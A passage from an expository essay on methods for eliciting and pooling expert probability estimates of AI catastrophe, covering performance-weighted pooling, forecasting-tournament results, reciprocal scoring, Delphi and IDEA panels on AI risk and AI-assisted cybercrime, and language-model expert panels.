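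An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose the expert with the wide ranges has a calibration score of 0.83 and the one with the narrow ranges has 0.002. The products are about 0.19 and 0.003, so the first expert gets 98% of the weight, even though the second's information score is over seven times as high. Calibration nearly always affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands and information scores don't.

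The cutoff ensures that, in the long run, experts get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Without it, they could sometimes score higher by misreporting. The theory doesn't fix the level of the cutoff, so the software picks the one that gives the pool the best combined score on the calibration questions. The experts' distributions are then combined in a linear pool with these weights, which often includes only one expert.

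### How well the weights work

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. The performance-weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted pool in all but one study, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. This is weak evidence on its own, because the analysts chose the weights using the same questions.

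Most experts do badly on the calibration test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. In the 33 earlier studies, the best expert on a panel typically had a calibration score 890,000 times that of the worst.

Luck could produce such differences, so Cooke and colleagues tested for it. For each question, they randomly reassigned a panel's answers among its members, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from different people. If the real experts were equally skilled, this shuffling should make little difference to the panel's scores. They shuffled each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was better than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would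 produce two or three such studies. This suggests that some experts are better than others at saying how uncertain they are, at least within a single set of questions.

A stricter test is to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the pool on the rest. For a study with ten questions, Colson and Cooke set the weights on eight and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. The weighted pool did better in 26 of the 33 studies. In the larger set it did better in 42 of 49, which would happen by chance about twice in ten million tries.

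The weighted pool scored better overall in these tests because it was more informative, although it was slightly worse calibrated. In the 49 studies, its average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An engineer who needs a usable estimate may welcome narrower ranges, but equal weights might reasonably be preferred by a regulator worried about catastrophe, for whom a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide.

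The gain in accuracy is also modest if the organisers only want a best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting one. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool, so equal weights had an error only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling those, which requires no calibration questions. For the beef samples, the average of the middle estimates was 533, while both pools came close to the true answer of 200.

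### Few questions and unstable weights

Robert Clemen was the first to test the Classical Model on questions that were not used to set the weights. He left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that the weighted pool did better than an equally weighted one in nine, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the test with 28 studies and found that the weighted pool did significantly better, but they found no significant advantage when they later used 40 studies.

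Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool says 50%. If an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second's, so the pool moves to 68% heads and gives the missing tail only 32%. Leaving out a head shifts the pool toward tails by the same amount, so the pool always favors the wrong result for the missing toss. Over all ten tosses, this makes the probability credited to the pool for the actual results about a hundred times lower than it would be with equal weights.

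The reply answers Clemen's test well. Leaving out two questions in ten must tilt the weights in a similar way, so the weighted pool's later wins came despite this bias. But the coin example also shows that weights can be unstable, since a single toss changed them from 50:50 to 80:20. Weights were also unstable in a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, which used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but can't validate the weights in any particular study.

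The results on held-out questions also varied widely between studies, with the weighted pool's score ranging from 0.44 times the equally weighted pool's score in a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 times in a study of flight crew errors. The method did best when the panel contained at least one very well-calibrated expert.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, so a test by ecologists is useful. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the Classical Model to 58 experts' forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. They concluded that the model's weights can improve a pool, but that there is no guarantee of this in advance. They thought calibration questions were mainly useful for checking which pool best represents the uncertainty, even if that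 is the equally weighted one.

### One event with no close relatives

The Classical Model was built for quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and a single probability has no quantile bands for the true value to fall into. Asking experts how many people AI will kill by 2100 would only hide this problem. Everything above the 95% quantile counts as one band, so an expert could give excellent 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and still misjudge the probability of a 0.1% outcome by a factor of 100.

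Organisers could test experts on other improbable events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events a 0.38% chance and another gives each a 3% chance, the probabilities that the tournament's superforecasters and experts, respectively, gave to extinction from AI. If none of the events happened, it would take about 112 of them to favour the first forecaster by a factor of 20. Insurers could perhaps find 112 comparable flood risks. For AI catastrophe, the organisers would have to assume that someone good at judging rare floods is also good at judging a new technology.

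Choosing the calibration questions would also mean taking sides. Hemming and colleagues advise using questions that require the same knowledge as the main question, but experts on AI risk disagree about what that knowledge is. Questions about AI benchmarks would favour people who follow machine learning closely, while questions about how quickly past inventions spread would favour students of economic history. The second set would probably also have helped the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who expected slow change.

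Every use of the Classical Model involves some extrapolation of this kind because, as Colson and Cooke point out, the answers to the main questions rarely become known. But the extrapolation is much smaller for a volcanologist whose calibration questions and main questions both concern eruptions. The method is also labour-intensive. Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised meetings and advise against posting a questionnaire to a large group, which is roughly how a panel of 339 people has to work.

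An expert's forecasts of future findings reveal something about their likelihoods, but a sceptic's forecasts reveal only half of the likelihood ratio, the chance of a finding if no catastrophe is coming. Suppose A's prior for catastrophe is 0.1% and B's is 20%, and both give a finding a 10% chance of appearing if no catastrophe is coming. If A thinks the finding has a 90% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe, A's overall forecast is 10.08%, and if A thinks that chance is 10%, the forecast is 10%. No realistic number of questions could tell those forecasts apart, so they can't test A's view of what a world heading for catastrophe would look like. For B, the same two views would give forecasts of 26% and 10%, a difference organisers could check. But if B's forecast turned out to be wrong, they wouldn't know whether the error was in B's likelihoods or B's prior.

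### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament allows a test of this, because the same people forecast both extinction and events that have since been decided. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

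| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. In the second year, machine learning researchers became better calibrated, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

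A regulator could use these results to reweight the two groups. Treating each group as a single forecaster, the experts gave the four results in the table between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of 65 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results are independent, and a forecaster who underestimated language models on one question was likely to do so on all four. If the four results amount to one piece of evidence, the factor is about 2.8. Starting from equal weights, the experts would get between 74% and 98% of the weight, and the linear pool of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would rise from 1.7% to between 2.3% and 3.0%.

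That calculation leaves out the questions on which the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

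Even if only the AI questions are counted, they may not measure skill on the main question, because forecasting what AI will be able to do is different from forecasting what it will do to people. In 2023 the sceptics and the concerned group both expected AI to outperform humans at most economically relevant work by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. LEAP's medians suggest that very rapid progress by 2030 would roughly double the odds of a catastrophe this century. A superforecaster who accepted that ratio and took recent progress as a sign of the rapid scenario would move from 0.38% to about 0.8%, still far below the experts' 3%.

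The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on short-run questions and found no consistent difference in their estimates of long-run risk. Every correlation between accuracy and risk estimates was close to zero, so weighting participants by accuracy would have barely changed the tournament's estimates of extinction risk. But the accuracy score covers questions on everything from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, so it could hide a relationship between risk estimates and skill at forecasting AI in particular.

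Other evidence hints at a relationship between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament's results noticed that several of the strongest performers in a forecasting contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, including Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that people in the same community tend to share opinions.

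The results on the 38 questions also show how weighting by accuracy can reward forecasters merely for predicting no change. The typical participant did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Assuming no change worked well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A regulator who set weights by accuracy on these questions would give the no-change algorithm more weight than the typical participant, even though it would forecast a zero chance of human extinction.

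The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On this evidence, combining forecasts matters much more than choosing which group to favour. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

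### Scoring forecasts of extinction

The usual scoring rules differ in how they treat tiny probabilities. If a disaster happens, the Brier score is 0.998 for a forecaster who said 0.1% and 1.000 for one who said one in a million, although the second probability was a thousand times lower. Karger and colleagues therefore recommended in 2022 that tournaments on existential risk use a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two forecasters would then score −6.9 and −13.8, and anyone who said zero would score minus infinity.

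The organisers could never penalise forecasters for underestimating the risk of extinction, because they can pay out only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecast of 3% scores −0.03, one of 0.1% scores −0.001, and one of zero gets the best possible score. Someone who cared only about the prize should therefore say zero, whatever they believed. Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates do more harm. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. They would rather have honest probabilities and let policymakers decide how much caution the stakes require.

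#### Rewarding people for predicting each other

In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They can pay people as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the outcome. The 2022 tournament used a version of this method.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, offering the first group prizes for accuracy, the second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third group prizes by lottery.

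The second group's middle estimates were as accurate as the first group's, and both were clearly better than those of the third (lottery) group. When the researchers scored the full range of each person's forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first but still beat the third. Participants therefore took nearly as much care when predicting other people as when predicting the world.

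The researchers then used the method on a question whose answer nobody could check. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies similarly, and the researchers think the rankings hold up well in hindsight.

The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that people who do serious work on a question expect one another to reach the same answer, which the researchers describe as having a common prior. This assumption fails for AI catastrophe, because A and B could both work for months and still expect to end up far apart. In the researchers' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500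 million after serious work, and none of them would gain by departing from the others. If everyone knows that Anna will do the serious work, Bob and Charlie have to do it too, provided they expect it to lead them to her answer.

When forecasters expect to disagree, the prize rewards conformity. In 2022, someone might have had good reason to think AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If the prize were for matching the superforecasters, that person would have done best by giving the superforecasters' answer of 2.3%. A higher answer would have scored worse, even though AI did win gold in 2025.

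Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster who finds it can safely use it. An employee who has seen a laboratory's confidential results can't rely on this, because the other team has no chance of finding them. The researchers also list laziness and collusion as dangers, and they warn in their 2022 paper that two teams may agree because they share the same misconceptions.

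In the tournament, participants who predicted others' views well gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Weighting participants by this skill would therefore lower the combined estimate, while weighting them by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions would hardly change it. If both measures identified good judges of long-run risk, the two results should be closer. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those whose own estimates are close to the median predict it well without knowing anything more about AI.

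Organisers can reduce the pressure to conform by asking each forecaster for two numbers, their own probability and a prediction of the other team's median. A forecaster could then report 20% and predict 1%. But the prize would depend only on the prediction, so it would give the forecaster no reason to take care over the 20%.

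## Does structured discussion bring experts closer to the truth?

Like a prize for matching other people's answers, an ordinary meeting can reward conformity, and people often defer to the most senior or most talkative person. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without this pressure to conform.

In a Delphi study, as *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments without names, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

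Anonymity makes it easier for experts to contradict a famous colleague or change their minds without embarrassment. Because the facilitator controls the feedback, a good argument from a quiet person reaches everyone. But experts can still see where the majority stands, so some pressure to conform remains.

Gene Rowe and George Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews controlled experiments on Delphi groups. These groups were more accurate than an average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

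These results favour Delphi over a simple average, although a count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were. The experimenters also had to use questions with known answers, and often asked students general-knowledge questions. Questions about AI catastrophe have no known answer, and the experts may have defended their positions in public for years.

### Agreement without new reasons

Answers in a Delphi study usually move closer together, but this doesn't by itself show that they have become more accurate. Suppose three experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. They see that the median is 1%, and each moves halfway towards it simply to be closer to the group. Their new answers are 0.55%, 1% and 10.5%.

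The range has halved, but the median is still 1%, so its accuracy hasn't changed. The linear pool has dropped from 7.0% to 4.0%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. A second round improves the forecast if the experts with the weakest grounds revise their estimates most, but those who revise most may just be the most agreeable. Dropout can also narrow the range. If the expert who said 20% leaves after the first round, the panel looks more united even though nobody has changed their mind.

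Experts can also agree too soon. In the earlier example, two experts each moved from 1% to 10% on independent evidence. If a facilitator shares only their numbers, they will see that they agree and stop at 10%. If they explain their evidence to each other, both should move to 55%. A Delphi study therefore has to circulate reasons as well as numbers, and useful discussion can move a panel outside the range of its original answers.

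*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It advises researchers to set the stopping rule in advance and report how many people dropped out between rounds.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran an unusually large Delphi study of AI risk from September to November 2025. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

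For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A rubric defined each level in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy. Severe harm included up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a total surveillance state. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, which left losses between those amounts outside both levels.

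The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In later rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers, other people's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for six of the risks.

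| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at or above 5%.

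Adding these probabilities would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. With enough overlap, the overall chance could be little more than 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for an estimate of the overall chance.

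#### Why the numbers are so high

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for a global catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference must come from the definitions. LEAP's catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths, while a financial loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, is enough under the Delphi rubric. When LEAP asked its experts about an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, their median for 2050 was 62%, compared with 2% for the global catastrophe.

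The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas LEAP reports medians. The choice between mean and median matters most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues found theirs did about the probability of catastrophe.

The selection of experts may have raised the estimates further. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey, and others put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the mean might vary between similar panels. It doesn't correct for these possible biases, so it doesn't measure how close the mean is to the truth.

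A headline in MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reads that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The text below it attributes this to experts' judgment, but someone who remembers only the headline will mistake a panel's average opinion for a measured risk. The paper more carefully describes the percentages as summaries of belief.

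#### What the rounds changed

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The published results don't compare the rounds, so they can't show whether or how discussion changed the estimates. The researchers have released their data, so others may be able to check. Even stable answers would be hard to interpret, because the survey software filled in each person's earlier answers and leaving them unchanged took no effort.

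The researchers did test for consensus on other questions, such as how vulnerable different groups are to each risk on a scale of 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of 5, but only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable" (a median of 3). Part of this gap comes from the rule itself, because a median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, which is already close to the required 60%, while the median can be 3 even if few people chose 3.

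Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk gives little reason to expect this, because most of the disagreement remained afterward.

### Small panels on AI and cybercrime

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of Delphi that doesn't aim for consensus. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply it to AI. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group, and then privately revise them if they wish. The organisers combine the final estimates with a formula.

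For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. An expert might say 30%, with a range of 20% to 50%, and be 80% confident in that range. Asking for the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people often give ranges that are too narrow when asked for 90% certainty.

#### Two groups, two answers

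*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, and presented five hacking challenges of increasing difficulty. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest the model could solve.

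The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. They discarded the answers of two of those seven, who had misunderstood the question, but kept the early answers of two others who had left halfway through. The estimates for the three hardest challenges therefore came from five people.

The experts worked in two separate groups. For each challenge, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. The table shows their individual estimates for three of the challenges, with difficulty measured by the fastest human team's time.

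| Difficulty | Higher group, before | Higher group, after | Lower group, before | Lower group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27%, 28%, 30%, 35% | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25%, 25.5%, 75% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| 4 hours | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| 5.5 hours | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

By the last challenge, the members of each group largely agreed with one another, but one group averaged 72% and the other 38%, so at least one group must be badly wrong. If the study had used only one group, readers would have seen a nearly unanimous panel and had no reason to suspect that another group of experts would give a very different answer.

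The groups had settled on different arguments. People in the higher group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Those in the lower group argued that hacking challenges are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware has to work in messy conditions. Before the last challenge, one member of the lower group wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. The groups were tiny, so their members might have disagreed anyway, but this comment shows that discussion shaped at least one estimate.

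Everyone had the same 25% baseline and the same descriptions of the challenges, so the gap came mostly from different views of what success on a benchmark reveals about real crime. Murray and colleagues concluded that better tests of real-world harm would do more to settle the disagreement than more hacking challenges would. They considered the method promising but thought experts needed more time and more precise scenarios.

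#### A longer exercise with nine experts

A later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), gave experts weeks instead of minutes. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They estimated how AI would change ten parts of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, such as the number of attackers, the chance of breaking in and the size of the ransom. Between two rounds of private estimates, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters.

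The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an expert with better information than the rest of the panel should be far from the average and still confident.

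Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree. This aim is more modest than finding the right probability, and a panel of nine is better suited to it.

Experts don't always defer to a number they are given. In a small test for the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person in a field with a lot of real data, and a false probability of human extinction would be much harder to spot.

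### Language models as panellists

A panel of language models can finish a structured discussion far faster than human experts can. Lorenz and Fritz had five copies of a model play different experts and a sixth act as facilitator. To test accuracy, they asked the panels to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and were typically off by about five percentage points.

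This accuracy is impressive, but these tests had only one round, so they can't show whether discussion helps. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues tried a second round with simulated experts and found no significant improvement. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

When Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds, on the ransomware questions, their results suggested that agreement can be misleading. After discussion, the gap between different personas on the same model had fallen from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the gap between the same persona on different models had fallen only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Each panel became nearly unanimous around its own model's answer, much as the two human groups had. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and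 the differences between models, rather than by the final spread.

The nine human experts had also moved towards their panel's average between rounds, although they rarely gave that average as a reason in their written explanations. They may have been responding to good arguments or following the group without saying so.

Researchers can rerun a model panel with different evidence, an advantage over human panels, whose members can't forget what they have read. Lorenz and Fritz used a model panel to repeat an older expert study of sea-level rise, then added measurements published after that study. The new evidence lowered GPT-5.1's median forecasts by 11% to 28%.

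### What discussion can repair

Discussion can correct a misread question if someone on the panel has read it properly. In the pilot study, the expert who first said 75% for the easiest challenge dropped to 30% after talking to two people who had said about 25%. That looks like a corrected misreading, though it could also be conformity. But the researchers did not confirm until after the workshop that the two experts they excluded had misunderstood the question.

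An error that most of the panel shares is harder to catch. The ransomware briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five panellists on each model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Discussion didn't fix this. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, and when they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

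Discussion is also a good way to share evidence that only some experts have. In the ransomware workshop, participants heard that LockBit, a criminal group, had asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. A cybersecurity expert who had considered only technical skill would then have reason to expect fewer new attackers, because AI can't supply the deposit.

When experts have different priors, a discussion can work perfectly and still move their answers further apart. Suppose A and B have reached 0.4% and 50% after each privately saw a different finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. They then explain their findings to each other, agree on what both mean, and update again. A moves to 1.6% and B to 80%, so the gap between them grows from about 50 percentage points to 78. An organiser who judged the discussion by convergence would call it a failure. The 2022 tournament's lack of convergence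 therefore does not prove that its participants learned nothing from one another.

This conversation also changes how the regulator should combine the experts' answers. Before it, the geometric pool of their answers is 6%, and the regulator gets 20% only by applying both likelihood ratios to their pooled prior. After it, A and B have each used both findings, so the geometric pool of their new answers is already 20%. If the regulator still multiplied their updates as though their evidence were separate, each finding would count twice and the result would be 80%.

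In most real discussions, people share some of their evidence and forget or withhold the rest. Organisers should keep every expert's first answer and ask what new facts or arguments led to each revision. They can then tell whether an expert moved from 20% to 10% after learning about a new safety test, which the panel can examine, or because the median was 5%. Revisions of the second kind make the panel look more certain without adding evidence.

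## What should a survey report when the gap remains?

Experts can disagree as much after a structured discussion as they did before it, and policymakers then have to act despite the disagreement. President Obama faced this problem in spring 2011, when intelligence officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that analysts can always condense such a range into a single, clearer figure.

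A single figure may be enough to choose an action, but not to decide what to investigate next, because very different panels can produce the same figure.

### Two panels at 10%

Suppose a regulator can buy a precaution that would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe, at 5% of what the catastrophe would cost. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. If both experts on a panel say 10%, their linear pool is 10%. If one says 0.1% and the other says 20%, the pool is still about 10%. A regulator who uses the pool should therefore buy the precaution in both cases.

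A study that could show which expert is right would be worthless to the panel that agrees on 10%, because both experts' answers lead to the same decision, but it would be valuable for A and B. On a scale where the loss from the catastrophe is 100, the precaution costs 5. If the study showed that A was right, the regulator would skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of 0.1; if it showed that B was right, the regulator would pay the 5. If A and B are equally likely to be right, the expected cost is 2.55 with the study and 5 without it, so the study is worth up to 2.45, nearly half the cost of the precaution.

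Real research would only make one expert more credible than the other. It would change this decision only if it favoured A over B by a factor of more than three, which would bring the pooled estimate below 5%. Such evidence may be hard to find, since even the best crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration was likely to close only about 5% of the gap. For the panel that agrees on 10%, the regulator would do better to look for evidence that neither expert has seen.

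Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence* lists three things that can vary while the probability stays the same: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information would change the estimate. A survey that reports only a probability, such as 10%, leaves out all three.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose number supports a restrictive policy therefore has to justify that number, and they see only three ways to do so.

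One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to look at similar cases in the past, as car insurers do. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.

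Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't show how skilled they are at judging rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying that forecaster with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score.

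These numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If every question were about a one-in-a-million event, about 300 forecasts would favour the better forecaster by a factor of 20. Organisers could therefore detect the exaggeration. The lack of similar cases is the more serious objection, because skill at judging floods, for example, might not carry over to AI.

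Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection makes estimates of AI risk too high, and that there is little evidence to change forecasters' minds. If they are right, the headline probabilities mostly reflect priors, but a survey can't test this without asking for those priors.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people see who makes accurate predictions about AI progress, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. This defence works better for forecasts about AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, than for forecasts about extinction.

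A stronger reply is that a government relies on a probability even when it declines to state one. If the regulator cares only about expected costs, refusing to buy the precaution because nobody can justify a number makes sense only if the risk is below 5%. The regulator doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need to judge whether the risk is above or below 5%.

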